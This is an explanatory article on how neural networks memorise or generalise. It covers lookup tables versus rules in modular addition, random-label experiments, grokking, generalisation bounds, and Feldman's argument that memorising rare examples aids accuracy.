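# Memorisation and generalisation in neural networks: lookup tables, random labels and training-set size

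## What it means to memorise and what it means to learn a rule

A neural network can learn to give the right answers on its training examples by memorising or by generalising. It memorises when it stores those answers one by one, in a way that doesn't help with new inputs. It generalises when it also answers correctly on inputs outside the examples, usually because it has picked up some regularity that the examples share. Modern networks often have far more adjustable numbers than training examples, and many of them still do well on new inputs. This contradicts the traditional view, which *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) describes and argues against, that such networks would memorise their examples and do badly on anything new. Much of the research into why these networks generalise uses tasks so small that a person can write out both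 the stored answers and the rule in full.

### Training, testing and the size of the weights

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The training set is a list of inputs, each paired with a label, which is the answer the network should give. In image recognition, for example, the input is a picture and the label might be "dog". Researchers keep a separate list of labelled inputs, the test set, out of training and use it to check whether the network has learned anything general.

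For each input, the network produces a raw score, called a logit, for every possible answer, and it gives the answer with the highest logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The loss measures how badly the network does on the training set. It is usually the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. With 113 possible answers, a network that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of ln 113, about 4.73. Training repeatedly shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch.

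This loss never quite reaches zero. A network that already has every training answer right can still lower it by widening the gap between the correct logit and the others, and the easy way to do that is to make the weights larger. Weight decay pushes in the opposite direction. The parameter norm, ‖θ‖, is the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), and weight decay is a penalty on it, which Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write as

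total loss = cross-entropy loss + α · ½‖θ‖²

The loss described above is called cross-entropy, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With weight decay, training can still reduce the total by finding smaller weights that give the same answers. The network's weights can therefore keep changing long after its training accuracy reaches 100%.

### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

The standard small task is modular addition, which people do when they read a clock and work out that five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. Addition modulo 113 uses a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The answer is the remainder after dividing the ordinary sum by 113, so 50 + 80 = 130 becomes 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers (the type of network that underlies today's language models) on this task.

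The 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs form a square grid with an answer in each cell. The training set fills in some of the cells and the network has to supply the rest, which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compare to solving a Sudoku. In their version of such tasks, each number reaches the network as a separate symbol with no internal structure, so nothing in the input marks 51 as the neighbour of 50. The network can learn the order of the numbers only from the equations.

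If half of the grid is used as the training set, it contains 6,384 pairs. A lookup table lists each of these pairs with its answer and has no entry or rule for the remaining 6,385. Each answer is one of 113 possibilities and takes log₂(113) = 6.82 bits to write down, so the table needs about 43,500 bits. Each pair added to the training set adds another 6.82 bits. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, use the general formula, n labels times log₂ of the number of possible labels, as the worst case for memorising a dataset. They note that a task with structure may have a much shorter description.

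Modular addition does have one. "Add, then take the remainder" is the same length whether it has to serve ten pairs or all 12,769.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what a rule looks like inside their transformers. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle and combines the angles of a and b into the angle of their sum. Then, for each candidate answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. With a single value of k, some wrong answer always scores 0.998, which is too close to the right answer's score, so the network adds up several such waves (five in the main network). They reinforce one another at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

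A smaller clock shows more clearly how compact such a rule can be. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a network on addition modulo 67 after placing the numbers on a circle. This allowed the network to reach perfect accuracy with only five artificial neurons and 20 parameters in total. At 32 bits per parameter, that is 640 bits, while the complete table of 4,489 answers needs about 27,000. The network they trained from scratch had 3,216 parameters and learned the same algorithm, but with more waves.

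### Telling a table from a rule

Training accuracy, the share of training examples that a network gets right, can't be used to tell whether the network has found the table or the rule, because both score 100%. On the test pairs, the rule still scores 100%, but the table has no entries for them, and guessing gives the right answer only about once in 113 tries, or 0.9% of the time. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30% of the grid, roughly 3,830 pairs. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low and came close to 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

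Test accuracy is also limited, because it measures only the network's outputs. A network that has learned the rule but still has a few thousand lookup-table entries can score 100% on both the training and test sets.

It also matters what one means by memorising, and usage varies a good deal. Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, collect the competing definitions. Some researchers use the word for any network with zero training error, which would make a network that has found the rule for clock arithmetic a memoriser too. Others mean a lookup table. Lukasik and colleagues themselves prefer a score for single examples, due to the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman:

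score = (chance of a correct answer when the example is in the training set) − (chance of a correct answer when it is not)

For the pair 50 and 80, a pure lookup table has the answer if the pair is in the training data and otherwise guesses, so its score is 1 − 1/113, or about 0.99. The rule gives the right answer in both cases, so its score is 1 − 1 = 0. Calculating the score exactly takes a lot of computation, because it requires retraining the network at least once for every example. Lukasik and colleagues instead estimated it from 400 random subsets of the data, each with 70% of the examples.

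The nearest-neighbour method is a borderline case. It stores every example, but unlike a bare lookup table it also has a rule for new inputs, which is to answer with the labels of the most similar stored inputs. This can work quite well on pictures. It would have no basis for choosing an answer in Power and colleagues' version of clock arithmetic, where no two symbols start out more alike than any other two.

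### Random labels

Researchers can study memorisation separately from rule learning by replacing the correct answers with random ones. They draw a random answer between 0 and 112 for each training pair and keep it fixed throughout training. If the answers changed at every epoch, there would be nothing to store. With fixed random labels, the inputs carry no information about the answers, and no description of the answers is on average shorter than the list itself. A network that gets all 6,384 of them right must therefore hold about 43,500 bits about them in its weights.

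Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made training on random labels a standard test when they found, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, that image-recognition networks fit such labels easily. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) summarises the outcome as low training error with both the original and the random labels, but high test error only with the random ones.

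A network trained on random labels may still do more than memorise. Random labels destroy the link between inputs and answers but leave the inputs unchanged, and pictures have plenty of structure of their own. Arpit and colleagues saw signs that networks make some use of shared patterns even when the labels are random. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training first on randomly labelled images can help a network with a later task, and under some conditions can hurt. Clock arithmetic is a cleaner case because its inputs are bare symbols, which have much less structure to learn.

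### Three kinds of cost

Discussions of memorising often turn on which solution is cheaper, the table or the rule, and the word covers three quantities.

The first quantity is storage, measured as the number of bits needed to write down a solution or the number of parameters needed to hold those bits. The second is weight size, the parameter norm that a solution needs to produce logits of a given size. Training can scale up the weights of either solution to make its answers more confident, so comparing norms means little unless the logits or the training loss are equal. The third is training time, measured in epochs or weight updates. Song and Ye measure memorisation time as the number of epochs a network takes to reach 99% accuracy on a training set of random labels, and generalisation time as the number it takes to reach 99% on unseen examples of the real task.

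A solution can be efficient by one measure but not by another. In the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, the rule needs smaller weights than the table for the same training loss, but the networks took much longer to learn it. The memorisation phase ended by about epoch 1,400, thousands of epochs before test accuracy rose. In Song and Ye's experiments, a larger network fits the same random labels in fewer epochs, so training time does not depend only on the number of bits to be stored.

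A rule that takes little storage can still have large weights. Pearce and colleagues found that their rule for addition modulo 67 was simple to describe as a handful of waves, but had a high norm when they multiplied the network's weights out into single large matrices. When they trained those large matrices directly, the network did not generalise, even with weight decay, until they split at least one matrix into a product of two smaller ones. Evidence that memorising takes few epochs therefore does not by itself show that it takes few bits or small weights.

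### Grokking

Grokking, named by Power and colleagues, is a jump in test accuracy that comes long after a network has fitted its training data. In their best-known example, a network learning division modulo 97 from half of the possible equations had nearly perfect training accuracy in under 1,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). Test accuracy barely rose before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. Grokking interests researchers because the lookup table and the rule seem to appear one after the other in a single network, which lets them compare the two. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change in Nanda and colleagues' network as a move from rote memorisation to principled understanding, although the measurements are of accuracy and the algorithm in the weights.

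Grokking depends strongly on the settings. Power and colleagues saw it mostly when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise in the time allowed. With more data, training and test accuracy rose closer together. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand small networks on a different toy task. With too little weight decay, a network only memorised; with more, it grokked; with more still, it went straight to the general solution; and with too much, it learned nothing. Experiments also disagree on what grokking requires. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked modular addition without weight decay or comparable regularisation, but Power and colleagues saw grokking in a million-step run without weight decay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

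### Five accounts

Researchers have given five main accounts of when a network stores its answers and when it finds a rule. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary networks have enough capacity to store any labels, so neither limited capacity nor the usual regularisation explains why they generalise. According to Arpit and colleagues, networks learn simple shared patterns first and memorise afterwards. Varma and colleagues propose that a network has two circuits, one that stores answers and one that computes the rule, and that weight decay favours whichever produces larger logits for the same parameter norm. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) report that language models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. According to Song and Ye, a network memorises first if storing the answers takes fewer epochs than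 finding the rule, and otherwise generalises without delay.

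## The case that networks can store any labels they are given

Before 2016, researchers usually attributed a network's success on new inputs to some limit on what it could fit. The limit might come from the network's design or from regularisation, which covers weight decay and other techniques that discourage complicated solutions. Zhang and colleagues designed their random-label experiments to test whether such a limit exists in practice. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) republished the experiments with a survey of later work. Researchers still disagree about what the experiments proved.

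### Scrambled labels and scrambled pictures

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs, ships and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Zhang and colleagues trained their networks on six versions of it. The first kept the true labels, the second gave each picture a probability p of having its label replaced with a class drawn at random, and the third used random labels for every picture.

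The other three versions kept the labels but changed the pictures. For "shuffled pixels", the researchers chose one rearrangement of the pixels and applied it to every picture in the training and test sets. This preserves all the information but separates neighbouring pixels. For "random pixels", they drew a new rearrangement for each picture, so little survives except the overall mix of colours. For "Gaussian noise", they replaced every pixel value with a random draw from a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the originals.

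The researchers expected training to fail to converge or to slow down a great deal, because random labels leave nothing to learn. Two of the network designs, Inception and AlexNet, were also convolutional, which means that they apply the same small set of weights to every patch of a picture. This suits photographs, but there was no obvious reason why it should suit noise.

Yet the networks fitted all six versions with the same training settings. The table gives results for networks trained on true and random labels, without weight decay or random cropping. The Inception and AlexNet networks are smaller versions of well-known designs. In the two plain networks, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

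| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The Inception network's 9.78% accuracy on new pictures is about the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so it learned nothing useful about them. The run that scored 85.75% used the same network and training method, and differed only in its labels. The random labels take little storage relative to the network's size. At log₂(10) = 3.32 bits each, the 50,000 labels come to about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per parameter.

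ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training pictures in 1,000 classes, was a harder test. A larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted any settings for the random labels, and thought some adjustment would probably have brought the training accuracy to 100%.

Random labels increased training time only by a small constant factor. The loss takes longer to start falling and then falls quickly. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the slowdown at 1.5 to 3.5 times. According to a reply in the essay's comments, a slowdown of perhaps a hundred times, or a failure to fit the random labels at all, would have supported the older theory. Networks fitted random pixels and Gaussian noise sooner than they fitted random labels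 on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images differ more from one another than two photographs of dogs do, which makes it easier to give each its own label.

The partly corrupted labels matter most for the question of tables and rules, because a network has to memorise the wrong labels to fit them but can still learn a rule from the true ones. At every level of corruption, the networks fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones. Test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels, and approached the 90% expected from guessing only as the last true labels disappeared. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a network can pick up whatever signal remains in the labels while it fits the noisy part by brute force.

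### Regularisation and the AlexNet exception

Zhang and colleagues then trained networks with and without regularisation. With true labels on CIFAR-10, the difference was small: the Inception network scored 89.05% on the test set with weight decay and random cropping, and 85.75% with neither. On ImageNet, the full set of techniques made a large difference, raising test accuracy from 59.80% to 77.84%. But even 59.80% is about 600 times the accuracy of random guessing, so these networks could generalise to some extent without regularisation.

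In most cases, regularisation also failed to prevent memorisation. With weight decay at its default strength, the Inception network and the three-layer plain network still fitted all the random labels on CIFAR-10, and the one-layer network fitted 99.21% of them. The larger Inception network fitted 91.18% of ImageNet's random labels with weight decay and dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training. Even when the researchers showed the smaller Inception network a differently cropped version of each picture in every epoch, it fitted 99.93% of the random labels after longer training.

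AlexNet was the exception. When trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights, it fitted all of CIFAR-10's true labels and scored 77.36% on the test set, but it did not converge on random labels. Storing random labels may have required larger weights than the penalty allowed, or training may have got stuck, which a different learning rate might have fixed. Zhang and colleagues report the failure for a single default setting and do not investigate it, so it is unclear which explanation is correct. Because of this failure, the claim that "networks easily fit random labels" holds for all four designs only without weight decay.

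Zhang and colleagues also show that training a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, favours small weights even without a penalty. Training from zero ends at the solution with the smallest norm among all those that fit the data exactly. They then fitted every training label in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a kernel method, which predicts by comparing a new input with all the training inputs. With no regularisation, the test error was only 1.2%. Preprocessing the images roughly halved the error but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. The two norms come from different versions of the inputs, so they are not strictly comparable, but the researchers take the result as a sign that a small norm is only a small part of the explanation for generalisation.

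### Fitting any labels with 2n + d weights

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a very simple network can fit any labels whatever. Suppose there are n different training inputs z₁, …, zₙ, each a list of d numbers, and n target values y₁, …, yₙ. The proof uses a network with two layers and n hidden units of the common ReLU type, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

c(x) = w₁·max(⟨a, x⟩ − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ·max(⟨a, x⟩ − bₙ, 0)

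Here ⟨a, x⟩ means multiplying each number in x by the matching number in a and adding the results. The network has d weights in a, n thresholds b and n output weights w, for a total of 2n + d parameters.

First, we choose the vector a so that every training input gets a different value of ⟨a, z⟩. This is always possible when the inputs are all different, and it places them at separate points along a line. We number the inputs in order along that line, with positions x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. Then we put one threshold just before each point, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ and so on. Unit 1 is then active for every point, unit 2 for every point except the first, and unit n only for the last.

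The third step finds the output weights one at a time. Only unit 1 is active at the first point, so w₁ must equal y₁ / (x₁ − b₁). At the second point units 1 and 2 are active, and since w₁ is already known, exactly one value of w₂ gives y₂. Each new unit outputs zero at all the earlier points, so its weight can be set to fit the new point without changing the network's output at the earlier ones. The matrix with entries max(xᵢ − bⱼ, 0) is therefore lower triangular with no zeros on its diagonal, so the equations have a solution for any targets.

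For example, let three inputs lie at positions 1, 2 and 3, with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 and targets of 1, 0 and 1. The first weight is 1/0.5 = 2. At the second input, unit 1 contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3, so unit 2 must contribute −3, which makes its weight −3/0.5 = −6. At the third input, the first two units contribute 5 − 9 = −4, so the third weight must be 10 to bring the total to 1. Other targets would change these three weights but not the number of units.

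This network is a lookup table with one unit for each entry. For CIFAR-10, where each cropped picture consists of 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 numbers, it needs 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table. A deeper network with k layers can do the same with roughly n/k units in each layer, while the total number of weights stays proportional to n + d.

The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. It gives no reason to think that ordinary training would find them, so the experiments are also needed. The proof also limits the number of weights but not their size. If two inputs lie very close together on the line, calculating the weights involves dividing by the tiny gap between an input and the threshold separating the two, which can make the weights enormous.

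### The classical bounds

These results challenged statistical learning theory, which is meant to guarantee that a model with few training errors will also make few errors on new inputs. Its standard results are upper bounds on the gap between training error and test error. A typical bound is larger for a more flexible class of functions and smaller for a larger training set. Here, the class contains every function a given network could compute with some setting of its weights. Such a bound is called uniform because it covers every function in the class at once.

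One measure of flexibility is Rademacher complexity. For a class H and training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, it is

R(H) = average over σ of [ max over h in H of (1/n) · (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)) ]

where each σ is +1 or −1, decided by the toss of a fair coin, and each function h answers +1 or −1. The expression in brackets measures how well the best function in the class can match one set of coin tosses. A class with a single function scores 0 on average. A class that contains a match for every set of tosses scores 1, the maximum.

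The formula closely resembles a random-label experiment. Because their networks fitted random labels almost perfectly, Zhang and colleagues expect the complexity to be about 1, its maximum. They tested ten or more classes rather than two, but treat the extension to two as straightforward. A bound with maximum complexity allows the largest possible gap between training and test error, so it is vacuous because it would hold for any network.

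The same reasoning applies to the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. For the network in the 2n + d proof, it is at least n. A bound based on the VC dimension is useful only if the training set is much larger than the VC dimension, but these networks can store arbitrary labels for more examples than the training set contains.

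Uniform stability fails for another reason. It measures how much the outcome of training can change, in the worst case, when one example in the training set is replaced by another. It depends on the training procedure and not on the labels, so it has the same value for true and random labels and can't explain why a network generalises from one and not the other. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* points out that two of the five researchers, Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, had published a stability bound for neural networks shortly before.

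*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* explains why the random-label results rule out one possible defence of the classical theory, that training reaches only a minority of the functions a network can represent and that these are simple enough for the bounds to work. Zhang and colleagues call the size of this reachable set the effective capacity, meaning the number of functions in it, not the number of stored bits. If the reachable functions formed a simple class, training error and test error would have to be close for all of them. Test error on random labels is bound to be high, so training error would have to be high too, but it was close to zero.

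The paper adds a simpler argument that applies to any data with noisy labels. Suppose even the best possible model gets a share q of new examples wrong. A network that fits its training set perfectly has a training error of zero and a test error of at least q. The gap between them is therefore at least q however many examples there are, and no bound on the gap can be lower than that.

*When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) describes work by Gil-Fuster and colleagues in which quantum neural networks with few qubits and few parameters also fitted random labels. Uniform bounds can be vacuous for these networks too.

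### Whether generalisation itself was unexplained

Researchers largely agree that these particular bounds fail, but disagree about how much else fails with them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, takes a narrow view of the failure. It concludes that simple uses of Rademacher complexity and bounds based only on a network's architecture are usually too weak, but that the experiments give no reason to doubt that networks generalise.

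Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2016 that nobody had yet found a precise formal sense in which such enormous models are simple. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) drew a broader conclusion in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, crediting Zhang and colleagues with showing that a network's performance in training could tell us "nothing at all" about its performance on new examples. According to *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, a commentary printed with the 2021 version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, the question in the commentary's title had come to motivate the theory of deep learning.

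After 2016, many theorists tried bounds that depend on the trained network as well as on the class it belongs to. The random-label experiments do not rule out such bounds, because a network trained on true labels may differ measurably from one trained on random labels. Several of these bounds used the size of the weight matrices and the margin, which is the amount by which the correct answer's score exceeds the highest other score.

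*The other paper that killed deep learning theory*, a sequel to the LessWrong essay, describes how Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter tested these bounds in 2019. They trained five-layer networks on increasingly large subsets of MNIST, stopping each run when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell as the training set grew, but the bounds rose.

Nagarajan and Kolter also built a task that shows why uniform bounds fail. The inputs lie on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.1, and the network has to tell which sphere a point comes from. Its test error fell with more data. But when they moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and swapped its label, the network got all of them wrong. Its decision boundary mostly ran between the spheres, as it should, but around each training point it bulged far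 enough to take in the nearby part of both spheres. A uniform bound has to allow for the moved points as well as for ordinary new ones, so it becomes vacuous even though the network generalises. The result also suggests that a network can retain traces of single examples and still work well overall.

Wilson (2025) challenges the broader conclusion most directly, arguing in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. His first point is that other models behave the same way. He takes a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰ and penalises higher powers more heavily than lower ones. This model fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method much older than modern deep learning, gives the same result as a network when trained on CIFAR-10 with partly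 corrupted labels. It fits every label, and its accuracy on new pictures declines gradually as the corruption increases.

His second point is that older theory already covers these cases. One such result depends on how small a file can hold the trained model. If the file takes C bits, in a format chosen before anyone sees the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

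A lookup table for 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels takes about 166,000 bits. With δ = 0.05, the square-root term in the bound is 1.07, so the bound permits any error rate up to 100%. More data would not help, because the table grows in proportion to n. For a rule as short as the 640-bit network for the 67-hour clock, the term would be 0.07 with the same number of examples, and it would keep shrinking as n grew. The bound does not depend on how many other functions the network could have represented.

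In 2021, Zhang and colleagues themselves proposed that a good measure of generalisation can't come out the same for natural and randomised data. Wilson applies this test and finds that Rademacher complexity and the VC dimension fail, but that the file-size bound and a related family called PAC-Bayes bounds pass. He cites Dziugaite and Roy, whose 2017 PAC-Bayes bounds were informative for networks trained on ordinary MNIST but vacuous for networks trained on a noisy version. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues guaranteed, with 95% probability, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a model with millions of parameters. Wilson also complains that the 2021 survey has a single sentence on PAC-Bayes. A commenter on the first LessWrong essay similarly objects that a standard textbook from 2014 already covered bounds that avoid the problem.

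The inner layers of a trained network can also differ depending on whether the labels were true or random. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the comparison with a plain network, a convolutional network and an LSTM (a type of network for sequences). The LSTM did not fit the random labels perfectly, which is another exception to the claim that networks can store any labels. The inner layers had a low effective rank with true labels, meaning roughly that they used few independent directions, and a much higher rank with random labels. This fits Wilson's view that the solution for true labels is simpler, though it is an observation and not a bound.

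*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* agrees with Wilson that the classical theory was never refuted. Its theorems only give conditions that guarantee good results, and a network can do well without meeting them. But the paper denies that the compression bounds supply the missing explanation. They are tight only if the models that fit the data also happen to be compressible in the chosen format, and a different format can make a short description long. Lotfi and colleagues justify assuming compressibility by pointing to the large amount of structure in real datasets, but according to the paper, that kind of assumption still needs an explanation.

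Wilson offers evidence for this assumption. He cites Goldblum and colleagues, who found in 2024 that neural networks tend towards outputs with short descriptions and that real-world data has the same tendency. He also cites Chiang and colleagues, who in 2022 drew weights at random until they found a set with a low training loss, and got test results competitive with those of ordinary training. That would make sense if, among the weight settings that fit natural data, far more generalise than don't. These findings make the assumption more plausible, but they don't show that it follows from anything more basic. A file-size bound can show that a particular trained network has learned something shorter than a lookup table, but it doesn't explain why training arrived at a compressible solution when the same network had room for the table.

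## The case that networks learn shared patterns first and store the exceptions

A network with room for a lookup table could still end up with a rule if training reaches the rule first. Arpit and colleagues argued in 2017 that something like this happens with real data. They accepted Zhang and colleagues' finding that networks can memorise noise, but their experiments suggest that a network first learns simple patterns that many real examples share, and only later fits the examples those patterns miss. Most of this evidence is about the order in which a network learns. Researchers needed a different kind of measurement to find out what it has stored by the end, and they developed one from 2019 onwards.

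### Training on noise and training on real data

Arpit and colleagues treated memorisation as whatever a network does when trained on noise, without defining it formally, and looked for signs that networks do something else with real data. They borrowed two kinds of noise from Zhang and colleagues, random labels and images of Gaussian noise. Most tests used plain two-layer networks on MNIST's handwritten digits or a small version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10.

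If a network stored every example separately, no example should be much easier to learn than another. The researchers trained a plain network for a single epoch from 100 different random starting points, shuffling the data each time, and recorded how often it got each of 1,000 examples wrong. With real data, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. Noise pictures were all about equally hard, with error rates that varied only as much as chance would produce over 100 tries. With random labels on real pictures, the error rates varied much less than with real data but more than chance would produce, which suggests that the network still made some use of patterns in the pictures.

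A second test measured how much the training loss depends on single examples. For an example x, the researchers calculated

g(x, t) = ‖∂Lₜ/∂x‖₁

where Lₜ is the average loss after t weight updates and the bars mean the sum of absolute values over all the pixels. The result shows how much the later loss would change if someone had slightly altered x before training. They averaged it over the course of training for a tiny network, with two layers of 16 units, learning 1,000 shrunken digits. With real digits, only some of the examples had a large effect. With random data, nearly all of them did, as one would expect if the network had to store each one. Arpit and colleagues draw a cautious conclusion, that the network probably does not memorise real data, or at least not in the way it memorises noise.

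The third test measured the complexity of the function the network had learned. An input x is a "critical sample" if the network gives a different answer for some x̂ with ‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ r, which means that no pixel differs by more than r. The researchers set r to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change too small for a person to notice. The critical sample ratio is the share of inputs for which a search finds such an x̂. A high ratio means that many inputs lie close to a boundary between two answers, so the function must have many such boundaries. On CIFAR-10, the ratio for held-out pictures rose during training and then levelled off, and it was higher for networks trained on either kind of noise.

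The clearest evidence about the order of learning comes from training sets in which 20% to 80% of the labels were random. Accuracy on held-out pictures with true labels peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set. It then fell as the network fitted the random labels, while the critical sample ratio rose sharply. If the network stored examples in no particular order, we would not expect its accuracy on new pictures to rise first and then fall.

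### Training time, network size and dropout

Arpit and colleagues also measured how many epochs a network takes to reach 100% training accuracy. They added noise to the inputs rather than the labels, by replacing some share of the training pictures with random pixels. They first varied the number of examples with the network fixed at 4,096 hidden units, then varied the network's width with the number of examples fixed at 50,000.

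Larger training sets took more epochs to fit with both real data and noise, but the increase was much steeper with noise. Arpit and colleagues attribute this to the patterns in real data. Another picture of a handwritten 7 mostly repeats what the network has already learned about 7s, but another picture of random pixels is one more item to store. Widening the network reduced the number of epochs up to a point, which came at a smaller width with real data. The experiment doesn't show how training-set size affects the time needed to fit random labels on real pictures. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, report that the number of epochs falls as the training set grows, even with random labels.

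When part of the MNIST training set was noise, the networks that did best on held-out digits were larger than those that did best with clean data. Arpit and colleagues suggest that extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned about the real digits. On CIFAR-10, they found the same trend for noise images but no relationship for random labels.

Finally, Arpit and colleagues tested whether regularisation could limit memorising without harming learning. For each technique and strength, they trained one network on CIFAR-10 with random labels and another with true labels. Dropout worked best, especially when combined with training on pictures slightly altered to fool the network. It greatly reduced how many random labels the network fitted, but barely changed the best accuracy on real held-out pictures. Zhang and colleagues had found that networks usually fitted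 random labels despite regularisation. That result is compatible with Arpit and colleagues' claim that regularisation mainly limits the speed of memorising.

They conclude that how much a network memorises depends on its training data as well as on its design and training method. If so, no measure of capacity that ignores the data can explain why networks generalise.

### What the network has stored by the end

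The main objection to this account is that "simple patterns first" describes only the order in which a network learns, not what it has learned by the end of training. A network might learn the common patterns in a few epochs and then spend hundreds more storing every example they don't cover. The one-epoch test stops too early to rule this out. This must have happened in the runs with partly random labels, since the networks ended up fitting the random labels as well.

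Feldman (2019) makes a similar criticism of the regularisation results in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. With true labels, almost all the regularised networks still reached nearly perfect training accuracy, while their test accuracy was at most 78%. Only two techniques, both of which alter the input pictures, kept training accuracy lower, at around 97%. With those two, the networks that fitted fewer random labels also did worse on real pictures. Feldman therefore reads the experiment as indirect support for the view that memorising is useful.

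Feldman's score measures how much a trained network's answer on a single example depends on that example being in the training set. It is the chance of a correct answer when the example is included minus the chance when it is left out. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed level, such as 0.5.

Averaged over training sets, the mean memorisation score equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. A network with 100% training accuracy and 78% test accuracy should therefore have a mean score of about 0.22. Over the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, the scores would add up to about 11,000, which could mean 11,000 completely memorised labels or a larger number of partly memorised ones. The objection is therefore serious, because even if the network learned shared patterns first, it ended up memorising a good part of its training set.

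But the score only measures whether the network needs an example. Like test accuracy, it can't detect table entries left over in a network that has also learned the rule, so a low score doesn't prove that the weights retain nothing about the example.

### Why storing a rare example can help

Feldman argues that memorising odd examples may be necessary for the best possible test accuracy, whereas classical theory treats it as a mistake that good training should avoid. His reason is that real data has a long tail. A class such as "bird" contains many kinds of picture, with different species, angles and backgrounds. A few kinds are common and many are rare. When a kind appears only once in the training set, the network may have no basis for labelling other pictures of that kind unless it stores that example's label.

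Suppose a training set contains 1,000 bird pictures of the following kinds. Assume that a network guesses among ten classes when shown a kind it has never seen, and that one stored example is enough for it to recognise the whole kind.

| Kinds of bird picture | Number of kinds | Share of birds, per kind | Kinds seen exactly once | Accuracy gained on new birds by storing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
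| Common | 10 | 6% | none | none |
| Uncommon | 200 | 0.1% | about 74 | 6.6 percentage points |
| Freak | 200,000 | 0.0001% | about 200 | 0.02 percentage points |

A picture of a common kind has a score close to 0, because the training set contains about 60 others like it. Every picture that is the only one of its kind has a score of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, whether it is uncommon or a freak. Storing the 74 uncommon pictures helps, because the same kinds will turn up again among new pictures. Storing the 200 freaks barely helps. But a single picture doesn't show which group it belongs to, so a network can only gain the 6.6 points by storing the freaks as well.

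Feldman proves a general version of this for a simplified setting in which the labels are correct:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ · (expected number of once-seen examples that the network gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here n is the number of training examples, α is the frequency of a kind, and E means the average over kinds. The ratio τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once, which is about 0.00027 for the birds. A network that stores none of the roughly 273 pictures whose kind appears only once gets 90% of them wrong, or about 246. Multiplying 246 by 0.00027 gives the same 6.6 percentage points.

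For a more realistic case, Feldman takes 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. With ten classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a network that doesn't fit these lone examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

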